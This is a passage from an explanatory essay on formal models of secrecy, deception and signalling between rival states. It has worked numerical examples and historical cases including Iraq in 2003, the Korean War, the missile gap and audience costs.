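Everyone's payoff falls or stays the same as *β* increases. The figures below use the same example, again with 80% accuracy when nobody jams the signal.

| *β* | When the rival attacks | Risk of attack for an unarmed holder | Holder's payoff with a jammer | Holder's payoff without one | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | After 69% of alarms | 14% | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
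| 0.5 | After every alarm | 20% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | After every alarm and 44% of all-clears | 56% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

A rival that suspects jamming puts less trust in an all-clear and attacks more often. This deters some building, but it also endangers holders that have built nothing. Ma and colleagues attribute the rival's loss to these mistaken attacks. In this example, the rival also loses because more holders have jammers as *β* rises, and the share that build increases from 25% to 65%, even though any given holder is less likely to build.

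An innocent holder is safer when *β* is 0.1 than when it is 0.5, because the rival attacks in 22% of confrontations instead of 35%. The proportion of attacks that are mistaken can be misleading here, because it is higher at 0.1 (46%) than at 0.5 (29%).

A holder does at least as well with a jammer as without one, whatever the rival believes, and would most like to have one while the rival thinks it has none. A promise to give up the jammer is therefore hard to believe. When *β* is 0.5, the jammer is worth 0.08 to the holder. If the promise persuaded the rival to lower *β* to 0.1, the jammer would be worth 0.21, so the holder would have a stronger reason to keep it. This is another commitment problem, and it arises even if the balance of power never changes.

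Ma and colleagues write that both sides would gain if the holder could convincingly switch its jammer off. With these figures, however, the holder gains only if the rival is very suspicious. A holder known to have no jammer would get 0.44, which is more than the 0.28 it gets with a jammer when *β* is 0.8, but less than the 0.50 it gets when *β* is 0.5. A moderately suspected holder would therefore keep its jammer even if it could destroy it and prove that it had done so.

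*Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) presents a related model with a similar result about heavy suspicion. Both sides know how well the jammer works, but only the rival knows how good its own intelligence is. A better jammer makes the rival more aggressive and lowers the holder's payoff from refusing inspection, so the holder is more likely to let inspectors in.

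These results depend on each side knowing what the other believes. Ma and colleagues also consider a case where the holder cannot tell whether its rival is suspicious (*β* = 0.9) or trusting (*β* = 0.1). With poor intelligence (*α* = 0.55), the suspicious rival always attacks and expects a payoff of 0.735, while the trusting one expects 0.611. Suspicion no longer lowers the rival's expected payoff, because the holder cannot see the suspicion and so cannot respond to it. Governments seldom know each other's suspicions precisely, so the claim that less suspicion benefits everyone is less reliable than the reasoning about the jammer.

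### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro, Jelnov and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues all use the American-led invasion of Iraq to illustrate their models. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began on 20 March.

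Iraq had no such weapons. It had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center notice for a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Iraq's rival made the mistake at the centre of these models when it attacked an unarmed state because it could not be sure that the state was unarmed.

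On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons, which Washington expected to cause a large and rapid shift in power. Their model also explains why the United States attacked on weak evidence. A state that expects war to cost little needs little suspicion to justify it, and the Bush administration expected a quick and inexpensive victory, though it greatly underestimated the cost.

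Iraq's behaviour is harder to explain with the models. If it had nothing to hide, it should have wanted the Americans to know. Jelnov and colleagues answer that Saddam Hussein was the kind of holder for whom openness is worse than an attack. Many people in his ruling circle believed that he had the weapons. Admitting the truth would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world, and he thought it might encourage Iran and Israel to attack. He also did not believe that ground forces would reach the heart of Iraq, so he expected to survive whatever the Americans did. He later said that he kept inspectors out mainly because he feared Iran, which fits this account.

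Ma and colleagues cite Saddam as a leader who disrupted American intelligence. But in their model only a holder that is building a weapon has a reason to do that, and Iraq was not building one. Jamming does not explain why an unarmed state made itself look armed, unless the state was trying to deter a third country such as Iran, and the model has no third country. An unarmed holder might also want to be attacked, to win support at home and abroad. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser added such a holder to their earlier model in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*. Saddam fits this type poorly if he was counting on his regime's survival and trying to keep enemies away.

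Evidence from inside Iraq suggests that its behaviour was less deliberate. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes a leadership that could not decide how much to reveal, because both further admissions about past weapons and continued denial made it unlikely that other countries would lift their sanctions. Saddam also had trouble getting officials to carry out his policy. In August 1995 he ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, yet officials went on acting as if they had something to hide. The models treat the holder as a single player who knows its own secrets and chooses its own signals, but some of Iraq's suspicious behaviour may have come from officials who were not following Saddam's orders.

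The American side was not a single calculating player either. Jelnov and colleagues assume that intelligence has a known error rate, but in 2002 the government that wanted to act was also presenting the evidence to the public. Kaufmann, in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, concludes that the American public debate failed to challenge the administration's case. If officials exaggerated the threat, the decision to act partly shaped the warnings that the public and Congress were supposed to use in judging it.

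Scholars also disagree about whether fear of Iraqi weapons caused the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. The security school holds that the administration wanted above all to protect the United States from the combined danger of Iraqi weapons and terrorist groups. The hegemony school holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. One version of the hegemony view is that the United States needed to show its strength after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that only a victorious war could do this. If that is right, proof that Iraq had disarmed could have removed a public justification for the war but not the motive.

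The United States invaded Iraq even though the inspectors' findings in March 2003 were close to an all-clear. This does not show that suspicion was only a pretext, because a rival that distrusts its information may also attack after an all-clear, as in the example from Jelnov and colleagues. American officials had reasons for distrust, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before and was still not cooperating fully.

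How the administration decided to invade is harder to reconcile with the models. Inkstick's *The Iraq War Wasn't Simply a Mistake* points out that no options paper or National Security Council meeting examined whether the invasion was a good idea. Stieb notes that historians still dispute whether the diplomacy of late 2002 was a real attempt to avoid war or a way to justify a decision already made. If the decision came first, the inspections could have changed little. Leaders may still have acted out of fear of Iraqi weapons, but they did not weigh the chance of error as the rival in these models does.

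Lake, in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, accepts that private information and the lack of credible promises were central to the war, but thinks the case calls for a theory with more room for how people actually reason. Debs and Monteiro, by contrast, consider their own explanation sufficient. Iraq had disarmed in secret and could not easily prove it, which supports their account of why disarmament did not end American suspicion. The record gives less support to their account of the timing. Iraq had been under suspicion for more than a decade, and the larger change before 2003 was in American fears after 11 September. In the models' terms, the attacks could have raised the loss the United States expected from missing a weapon, and so lowered the level of suspicion at which it would go to war. The hegemony school can explain the same timing by a new need to display power, and the models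 cannot distinguish the two motives.

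## Revealing, concealing or bluffing about a capability

Iraq could not easily prove that it had no weapons. A side that has built a new weapon must decide whether to reveal it, and either choice can waste much of the weapon's value. Rivals have no reason to fear a weapon they have never heard of, but revealing it lets them start work on a defence.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate how secrecy can undermine deterrence. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but the machine cannot deter an attack because the Soviets have told nobody about it. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) describes a similar mistake by the real Soviet Union, which built Perimetr, a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation, and did not disclose it for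 some time.

Unlike the machine in the film, some real capabilities would work less well if everyone knew about them. Green and Long cite alleged American efforts to use cyber and electronic means to disable North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these methods exploit, it could repair them.

### A rule for revealing

Suppose the weapon is ready and the holder can prove it works. The holder wins a war with probability *p* if the weapon stays secret until the fighting starts, and with the lower probability *p′* if the rival has prepared for it. The two sides are again dividing something worth 1, war costs the holder *cH* and the rival *cR*, and the holder makes a final demand.

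If the holder reveals the weapon, war is worth 1 − *p′* − *cR* to the rival, which will therefore concede up to *p′* + *cR*. If the holder attacks by surprise instead, it can expect *p* − *cH*. Revealing is better when

*p* − *p′* < *cH* + *cR*.

The left side is the military advantage the holder gives up by losing surprise. The right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. The holder gets all of that saving because it makes the final demand.

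If a surprise attack gives the holder a *p* = 0.8 chance of winning and fighting costs each side 0.1, the attack is worth 0.7 to the holder. If preparation would cut the holder's chance of winning to 0.65, the rival will concede 0.75, so the holder reveals the weapon. If preparation would cut it to 0.55, the rival will concede only 0.65, so the holder hides the weapon and fights.

That war is wasteful. It is worth only 0.1 to the rival, so both sides would be better off with a settlement that gave the holder 0.8. But the rival would accept those terms only if it knew about the weapon, and once it knew, it could prepare and then concede less. The rival has the commitment problem here, because it cannot credibly promise not to prepare.

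The result also depends on who sets the terms. If the two sides split the savings from peace equally, the holder reveals only when *p* − *p′* is less than half of their combined costs. With an equal split, it would fight even when *p′* is 0.65.

A holder has more reason to reveal its weapon when countermeasures are expensive. If preparing costs the rival *k*, the rival will concede up to *p′* + *cR* + *k* to avoid the war and the expense. With *k* = 0.1, the rival concedes 0.75 even when *p′* is 0.55, and a holder that makes the final demand reveals its weapon.

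The holder may also be able to settle without revealing anything. If the rival already believes that the holder would win 65% of the time, it will concede 0.75. The holder can accept that and save its secret for a later dispute.

A side loses least by revealing a capability when its rival cannot use what it learns. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) describes a case from the American Civil War. In September 1862 a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded the Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, did not believe the Confederates' claims about their strength, so one of their generals let him ride along the lines and count the guns. The ride convinced Wilder that his position was hopeless, and he surrendered. Nothing he learned from it would have helped him hold the town.

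The rule does not cover a weapon that is still a year from completion, because revealing it could provoke a preventive attack. Its holder would prefer the rival to think the weapon is either many years away or already finished.

### Feigning weakness

In the rule above, the holder can choose to attack by surprise. In the model from Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010), war starts only if the rival rejects the holder's demand, so the demand may reveal the capability. A large demand suggests that the holder is strong, and a rival that refuses it will prepare for a hard war. A strong holder therefore wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if fighting starts.

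This example uses invented figures in Slantchev's model. War costs each side 0.1, and the rival can spend another 0.1 on preparations after rejecting a demand.

| Holder's chance of winning | Rival has not prepared | Rival has prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Weak holder | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Strong holder | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The rival is better off preparing if the holder is strong, but not if the holder is weak. It prepares only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the holder is strong. Before it hears the demand, it considers a strong holder and a weak one equally likely.

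In one equilibrium, a weak holder demands 0.60, while a strong holder demands 0.60 a third of the time and 0.75 otherwise. The rival accepts 0.60 but rejects 0.75 half the time, and it prepares for war whenever it rejects. Overall, one dispute in six ends in war. A strong holder that demands 0.75 is equally likely to get it or to fight a war worth 0.45, so it averages 0.60, the same as it gets by pretending to be weak.

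A weak holder benefits from the pretence because the rival knows that a modest demand may come from a strong one. The rival therefore concedes 0.60, when it would concede only 0.50 to a holder it knew to be weak. Slantchev suggests that this puts democracies at a disadvantage. If open debate reveals whether a government is willing to fight, an unwilling government gets worse terms and a willing one must run a greater risk of war.

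The model implies that a more valuable secret makes pretence less common. If a strong holder's chance of beating an unprepared rival rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the rival has more to fear from being unprepared. It therefore prepares once it sees a 17% chance that the holder is strong, instead of 25%. The modest demand it will accept falls slightly, to 0.58. Strong holders then pretend to be weak only a fifth of the time, and the chance of war rises from 17% to 22%.

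In this example, feigning weakness leads to a peaceful settlement on modest terms. With other figures, a strong holder would rather fight even a prepared rival than settle on those terms. The holder then makes the modest demand only because the rival may reject it and go to war unprepared. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war.

He also analyses a version in which both sides choose how hard to fight. Suppose fighting is equally easy for both, but the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the holder is too weak to fight. The rival then makes less than half the effort it would make if it knew the holder was strong, and the strong holder's expected payoff from war rises from 0.25 to 0.44. Each side believes it has a two-in-three chance of winning, and the strong holder has no incentive to correct the rival's optimism.

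Slantchev's main historical case is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, the United States had to decide whether to invade North Korea and looked for signs that China would intervene. China issued warnings but made few visible preparations. In late November, General MacArthur's headquarters estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers had entered North Korea. They hid by day, and those who had to march in daylight were under orders to stand still whenever an aircraft appeared. They defeated the offensive that MacArthur launched on 24 November.

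Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, because an early and open entry might have persuaded the United Nations forces to stop. Slantchev answers that American aircraft could have destroyed an exposed army before it fought, and that the United States might have committed more forces. By hiding its troops, China gave up some chance of deterring the advance but improved its prospects if deterrence failed. This account fits the known facts, but Slantchev infers the motive from China's situation. China might also have hidden its army because it had already concluded that the Americans would not stop.

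### Secrecy when proof is free

A strong holder in Slantchev's model cannot prove its strength without giving something up. Lindsey points out that if it could, it would do so. In the example above, it could then demand 0.75 without any risk of war.

Meirowitz and Sartori, in the working paper *Secrecy and War* and a 2008 article, study why states have such secrets. If a rival could predict exactly how heavily the holder had armed, it would concede accordingly and there would be no war. But a holder sure of those concessions could save money by secretly arming less. Each side therefore has a reason to be unpredictable, even though the resulting uncertainty can lead to war. Lindsey notes that in their model too, peace is possible if states can prove exactly what they have.

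Lindsey's own model gives a less hopeful result, because knowing the secret would help the rival decide where to defend. The holder has a well-known plan of attack and may also have a secret alternative, but the rival can prepare for only one. The holder can prove what its alternative is worth at no cost, and the two sides then settle and split equally what they save by not fighting.

Suppose the well-known plan succeeds 45% of the time if the rival has prepared for it and 60% if the rival has not. War costs each side 0.05. One holder in ten is strong, with an alternative that succeeds 60% of the time against a prepared rival and 80% against an unprepared one. Three in ten are in the middle, with an alternative exactly as good as the well-known plan. The other six are weak, with an alternative that is never better than that plan. In equilibrium, the rival prepares for the well-known plan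 two-thirds of the time.

| Holder | Share if it proves its type | Expected payoff from war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.68 | Always fights |
| Middle | 0.525 | 0.50 | Always proves its type |
| Weak | 0.45 | 0.45 | Fights 22% of the time |

A strong holder does better by hiding its strength and fighting, even though proving its strength would take no resources. It can stay hidden while fighting only because some weak holders also fight. If only strong holders fought, the rival would take any attack as a sign of strength and prepare for the holder's secret plan. A weak holder gains when the rival overestimates it and guards against a secret plan it does not have. A middle holder keeps some surprise even after proving its type, because the rival still does not know which plan it will choose.

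War breaks out in 23% of these disputes, and weak holders start more than half of the wars. The rival could prevent them all by opening with an offer of a little over 0.51, which weak holders would prefer to fighting. But most weak holders will settle for 0.45, so the rival would rather risk war.

Lindsey finds that war is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable. The rival makes a generous offer if surprise would be devastating, and the holder reveals its capability and settles if surprise is worth little.

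American planning for the 1991 Gulf War illustrates what a holder can lose by revealing its plan. Both sides expected a direct assault on Kuwait to cause many American casualties, which American planners put at about 10,000. The planners expected only 3,000 to 5,000 if they attacked around Iraq's western flank instead. Iraq did not think such an attack was possible, partly because it did not realize how well satellite navigation would guide an army through the desert. The United States could easily have corrected this mistake, but Iraq would then have moved troops to defend its flank. The case explains why the Americans kept quiet, but it is much weaker evidence that Iraq would have left Kuwait if it had known.

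Lindsey cites France in 1756 as a state that gained from being overestimated. France planned to seize the British island of Minorca but pretended to be preparing an invasion of England. Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet in the Channel and sent only a small squadron to the Mediterranean, and France took the island. Fear of an invasion led Britain to put its ships in the wrong place rather than to make concessions.

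Lindsey also applies the argument to the atomic bomb in 1945. American officials considered demonstrating the bomb to Japan before using it, but decided against this partly because Japan might then have moved prisoners of war near likely targets or concentrated its fighters against the aircraft carrying the bombs.

### Disclosure in a long competition

These models describe a crisis that may soon end in war. In a long peacetime rivalry, a secret has military value only if war eventually comes. If surprise would raise the holder's chance of winning by 25 percentage points but the chance of war is one in twenty, the expected benefit of secrecy is only slightly more than 1 percent of the difference in value between winning and losing, so a modest political gain would justify revealing the weapon.

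Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that such competition can make disclosure worthwhile, and that the choice depends on how unique the capability is and how the rival will probably respond. A holder with another way of doing the same job loses less if the rival defeats the revealed one. A slow or ineffective response keeps *p′* close to *p*.

Green and Long's 2017 article contrasts a capability the United States concealed with one it revealed. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command. It kept the programme secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow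 was lying. It risked less by doing so because the intercepts were useful but not unique, new codes and procedures would have been expensive, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

The main case in *Conceal or Reveal?* is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, but it kept this secret because it feared that the Soviet Union would build quieter ones. A spy ring then revealed the secret, and the Soviet response was as damaging as the Americans had feared. The United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. Because the spy ring had already exposed the secret, the US Navy had one less reason for secrecy in 1986, when it published a strategy that included attacks on Soviet missile submarines.

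Green and Long conclude that the case confirms their predictions, and the secrecy of the 1960s fits them well, but this is only one case. The rival also responded with new tactics as well as new technology. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, observes that as Soviet missiles gained range and Western tracking improved, Soviet submarines stayed closer to home, where aircraft and surface ships could protect them. A holder trying to predict how a rival will respond to a disclosure has to consider both.

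Responding to Green and Long in *Correspondence*, Allison and Herzog (2020) raise the risk that technology will spread. A disclosure meant for one rival may show other states what is possible. Mahnken also considers the holder's next step. A holder whose next weapon is almost ready loses less when the rival learns to counter the current one. Past secrecy can also strengthen a disclosure, because a rival surprised by one weapon may suspect others.

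Secrecy also has a military drawback, because armed forces that cannot practise with a weapon may use it badly. France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy during the 1860s that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. The weapon had almost no effect on the Franco-Prussian War.

Holmes recommends revealing what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it. But a rival may not believe a claim without details, and enough detail to convince it may also help it prepare. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology in August 1980. The F-117 attack aircraft entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988. Meanwhile, according to Green and Long, American intelligence reportedly fed the Soviets false technical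 information. In 1988 the CIA judged that Soviet knowledge of stealth had improved, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft.

Domestic politics partly explains the timing. Brown spoke during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. Mahnken reports that Soviet spending on air defence grew by 8% annually after the aircraft entered service. But the aircraft was still secret when it entered service, so this growth is weak evidence of what the unveiling achieved.

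Jensen and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, return to the choice during a crisis. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, use a formal model to identify three situations that favour disclosure:

- **Substitution.** The holder is much stronger than its rival realises. Showing a new weapon can correct the mistake without a more dangerous display of force.
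- **Risk reduction.** The two sides are about equally strong, but the rival is gambling that it can push the holder without causing a war. A new weapon may make it reconsider.
- **Compensation.** The holder's forces have performed badly in another war. It reveals a weapon to stop rivals from lowering their estimate of its strength, as Russia may do after its losses in Ukraine.

All three depend on the rival noticing the weapon and understanding what it means. Jensen and colleagues therefore want governments to combine disclosure with diplomacy and to study how the rival's leaders judge military power. Their examples are mostly hypothetical, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Mahnken is more doubtful about disclosure in a crisis. He argues that a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political pressures driving the two sides towards war, and that disclosure works better in peacetime. The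 rule above gives another reason for doubt, because war is more likely in a crisis and surprise is therefore more valuable.

### Pretending to have a weapon

A holder with a small capability may pretend to have a larger one. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet Union flew its few new M-4 bombers past so that they looked like a much larger force.

The value of such a pretence depends on why the rival would attack. An opportunistic rival attacks because it expects an easy victory, so the possibility of a weapon may deter it. A fearful rival attacks to destroy the weapon, so the same possibility may provoke it. Suppose an opportunist gains 20 by attacking an unarmed holder and loses 80 by attacking an armed one. It attacks when it thinks the chance of a weapon is below 20%. A fearful rival with the losses used earlier for a hidden programme attacks when it thinks the chance is above 40%. An unarmed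 holder facing both is safe only if both rivals put the chance between 20% and 40%. The holder cannot control their beliefs that precisely, and an alarming report could raise the fearful rival's estimate above 40%.

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) study a small power that refuses arms inspections so that a large power cannot tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. The doubt can deter an attack, which reduces the small power's need to build the weapons. But, as in the models of hidden programmes, the large power sometimes attacks a state that has no such weapons.

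A bluff can also lead the rival to arm. Suppose a holder would win a war 40% of the time and the rival would normally concede 0.5 of a yearly pie. A bluff raises the concession to 0.7, but the rival also builds up its forces, so when the bluff collapses, the holder's chance of winning is only 30%. The rival then concedes 0.4 a year from that point on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bluff has to last at least four years for the holder to come out ahead.

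The best-known bluff of this kind followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The rocket that carried it was designed as an intercontinental missile. Over the next four years, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were mass-producing such missiles, but the Soviet Union had only a handful ready to fire. Many Americans feared a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Khrushchev gained little from these fears in the dispute over Berlin. In 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave the city, but they stayed.

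The bluff lasted as long as it did because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Satellites began photographing the rest in August 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, far fewer than the agencies had once predicted. Kennedy then let Khrushchev know that the United States was aware of its lead. On 21 October Kennedy's deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

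By then the United States was already building up its missile forces. President Eisenhower had increased spending on missiles after Sputnik, and in March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Minuteman missile and Polaris submarine programmes. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. Khrushchev's claims helped to start this build-up but were not its only cause. The programmes went ahead even though Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap.

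## Costly signals of the will to fight

The United States could count Soviet missile launchers by satellite, but it could not see whether Khrushchev would go to war over Berlin. A holder that wants to deter an attack has to convince its rival that it would fight back. A rival that threatens to attack unless the holder stops its programme has to convince the holder that it would carry out its threat. In both cases, a government that would back down has good reason to claim that it would fight.

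### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to make a threat believable. A government can *sink costs* by spending something it can't get back, whatever happens next. It can also *tie its hands* by doing something that hurts it only if the other side challenges it and it backs down. The usual example is a public threat, because a leader who makes one and then backs down may lose support at home. Political scientists call this loss an *audience cost*.

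This example, with figures from *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026), shows how a sunk cost works. The holder has something the rival may try to seize. A resolved holder values it at 3 and an unresolved one at 0.8. Either would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 1.5. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to a resolved holder and 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 to an unresolved one. Giving way is worth 0, so only a resolved holder fights. Rivals differ in how much they want what the holder has. All of them would attack a holder they knew to be unresolved, but 40% would hold back if they were sure it would fight.

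An unresolved holder that passed for resolved would keep the prize 40% of the time, which is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to it, so it would spend no more than that on the deception. Being seen as resolved is worth 0.4 × (3 − 0.3) = 1.08 to a resolved holder. If a resolved holder spends 0.32 or slightly more on an exercise with no military value, an unresolved one has no reason to copy it, and the rival learns which type it faces. The rival would learn nothing if the holder spent only 0.2, because an unresolved holder would spend that too.

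An audience cost must be larger than a sunk cost to deter bluffing, because a bluffer incurs it only if the rival attacks. That happens 60% of the time, so the audience cost must be at least 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53. But no one incurs it, because a resolved holder fights if attacked and an unresolved one makes no threat. This is why Fearon found that tying hands serves a government better on average than sinking costs, although it carries a greater risk of war.

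### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Treating these differences separately gives four kinds of signal.

| | Cost is the same whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on whether the sender carries out its threat |
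|---|---|---|
| Sender pays at once | **Sunk cost:** building a nuclear base in an ally's country | **Reducible cost:** evacuating families from a threatened base |
| Sender pays later | **Installment cost:** keeping the nuclear base running | **Tied hands:** threatening war in public |

The United States keeps nuclear weapons in several allied countries, although its long-range missiles make them militarily unnecessary. According to Quek, storage for them at European airbases cost $384 million in total to build, and a single base costs roughly $260 million a year to maintain. The yearly bill may therefore be stronger evidence of American commitment than the construction cost, but only if the ally's enemies expect future governments to keep paying it.

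A reducible cost is one that the sender partly recovers by fighting. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba and the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantánamo Bay. The evacuation would save lives in a war but would be wasted if peace held. Four days later Khrushchev proposed a settlement, shortly after receiving a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. He had also just learned that American forces were on a higher alert and that an invasion of Cuba might be close, so the effect of the hospital report can't be separated from the effect of the other warnings.

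Such preparations have a drawback for a holder trying to prevent an attack, because a government planning to strike first would make them too. Carl Spaatz, a former chief of staff of the US Air Force, thought shelters for Soviet civilians could be one of the best indicators of Soviet intentions. A holder that builds shelters to show it would resist may instead persuade the rival that an attack is imminent.

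Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
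| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat no more believable than no cost, except when the cost was reducible. This fits the example above, in which spending 0.2 proves nothing. The exception is less convincing because a threat with no cost should be equally believable in all four versions, but its scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore seems to have affected the scores more than the costs did in three of the four versions. Reducible costs may look effective partly because the no-cost threat had its lowest score in that version.

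In an earlier experiment by Quek, participants played a game for money. Those with more to fight for were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were no more likely to give way when they saw the signal. A signal can be costly enough to be honest and still fail because the other side does not draw the right conclusion.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has sorted AI policies into the same four kinds, but most of its examples, such as accounting for the chips in data centres, signal restraint rather than a will to fight.

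### Whether audience costs are large enough

In surveys, people punish leaders who make empty threats. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) found this even in China, in experiments with 5,375 adults. But this makes a threat believable only if the other side expects the punishment. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about an invented country that threatens an American base abroad and then does nothing. Respondents expected its leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if he had made no threat. Their expectations did not differ significantly between democracies and dictatorships, which contradicts the common view that democracies make more believable threats.

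The historical record is much less favourable to audience-cost theory. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any evidence of audience costs in crises since 1945. One reason is that leaders think it unwise to make threats that leave them no way out. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Kennedy's televised speech on Cuba is a standard illustration of the theory, yet Khrushchev does not seem to have taken American domestic politics seriously.

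Leaders who fail to carry out their threats have also met very different fates. Wolf, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that the American public largely approved when President Obama dropped his "red line" on Syrian chemical weapons, whereas Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert's government fell after he failed to deliver on his threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. However, Olmert did fight, with disappointing results, rather than back down.

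History may understate the effect, because an opponent facing a clearly binding threat should concede before there is a crisis for historians to study. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the doubts about the theory but are not persuaded by the case studies against it. Even so, in the example above, an audience cost would have to exceed 1.02 before an unresolved holder would rather fight than retreat. The surveys find a fall in approval, which is evidence that audience costs exist but not that they are anywhere near that large.

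A secret programme further weakens public threats as signals of the will to fight. Suppose the rival's leader publicly promises to attack if the holder builds a weapon. Voters can punish him for breaking the promise only if they learn that the weapon exists, and a leader who would rather not fight can say that the evidence is unclear.

### A signalling rule fixed in advance

Sawada and colleagues propose a different kind of commitment for governments that cannot create large audience costs. Before the holder knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it publicly adopts a rule that assigns a visible action to each level of resolve. Once it learns its resolve, it must take the assigned action, but it can still choose to fight or give way if the rival attacks.

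The signal can then cost very little. Without the rule, a resolved holder had to spend 0.32 because an unresolved one could copy its signal. The rule forbids copying, so the two holders' actions only have to look different. If the smallest visible measure costs 0.1, spending 0.1 is enough.

The costly action can also signal a lack of resolve. One type of holder has to take the action, and the expected cost is lower if the less likely type does so. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the holder will turn out to be resolved. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if resolved holders conduct the exercise and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if unresolved holders do. The best rule therefore has a resolved holder do nothing and an unresolved one conduct the exercise, which signals to the rival that the holder will not fight. The unresolved holder bears the cost of 0.1 and also loses the prize. It would never choose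 this once it knew its own resolve, but the rule is worth adopting beforehand because that outcome is unlikely. If the chance of being resolved is below one half, the best rule has the resolved holder conduct the exercise instead.

The next table compares the methods when the holder is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved.

| Method | Holder's expected payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
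| No signal | 0.35 | 44% |
| Audience cost of at most 0.2 | 0.42 | 40% |
| Sunk cost without a rule | 0.53 | 30% |
| Sunk cost with a rule | 0.64 | 30% |
| Audience cost of at least 0.53 | 0.69 | 30% |

A large audience cost is still best for the holder, since it reveals the same information and nobody incurs it. A small one does badly because unresolved holders bluff. When the audience cost is limited to 0.2, two in five of them make the threat. Rivals know this, so the threat deters only 20% of them instead of 40%, and some who expected a bluffer end up at war with a resolved holder.

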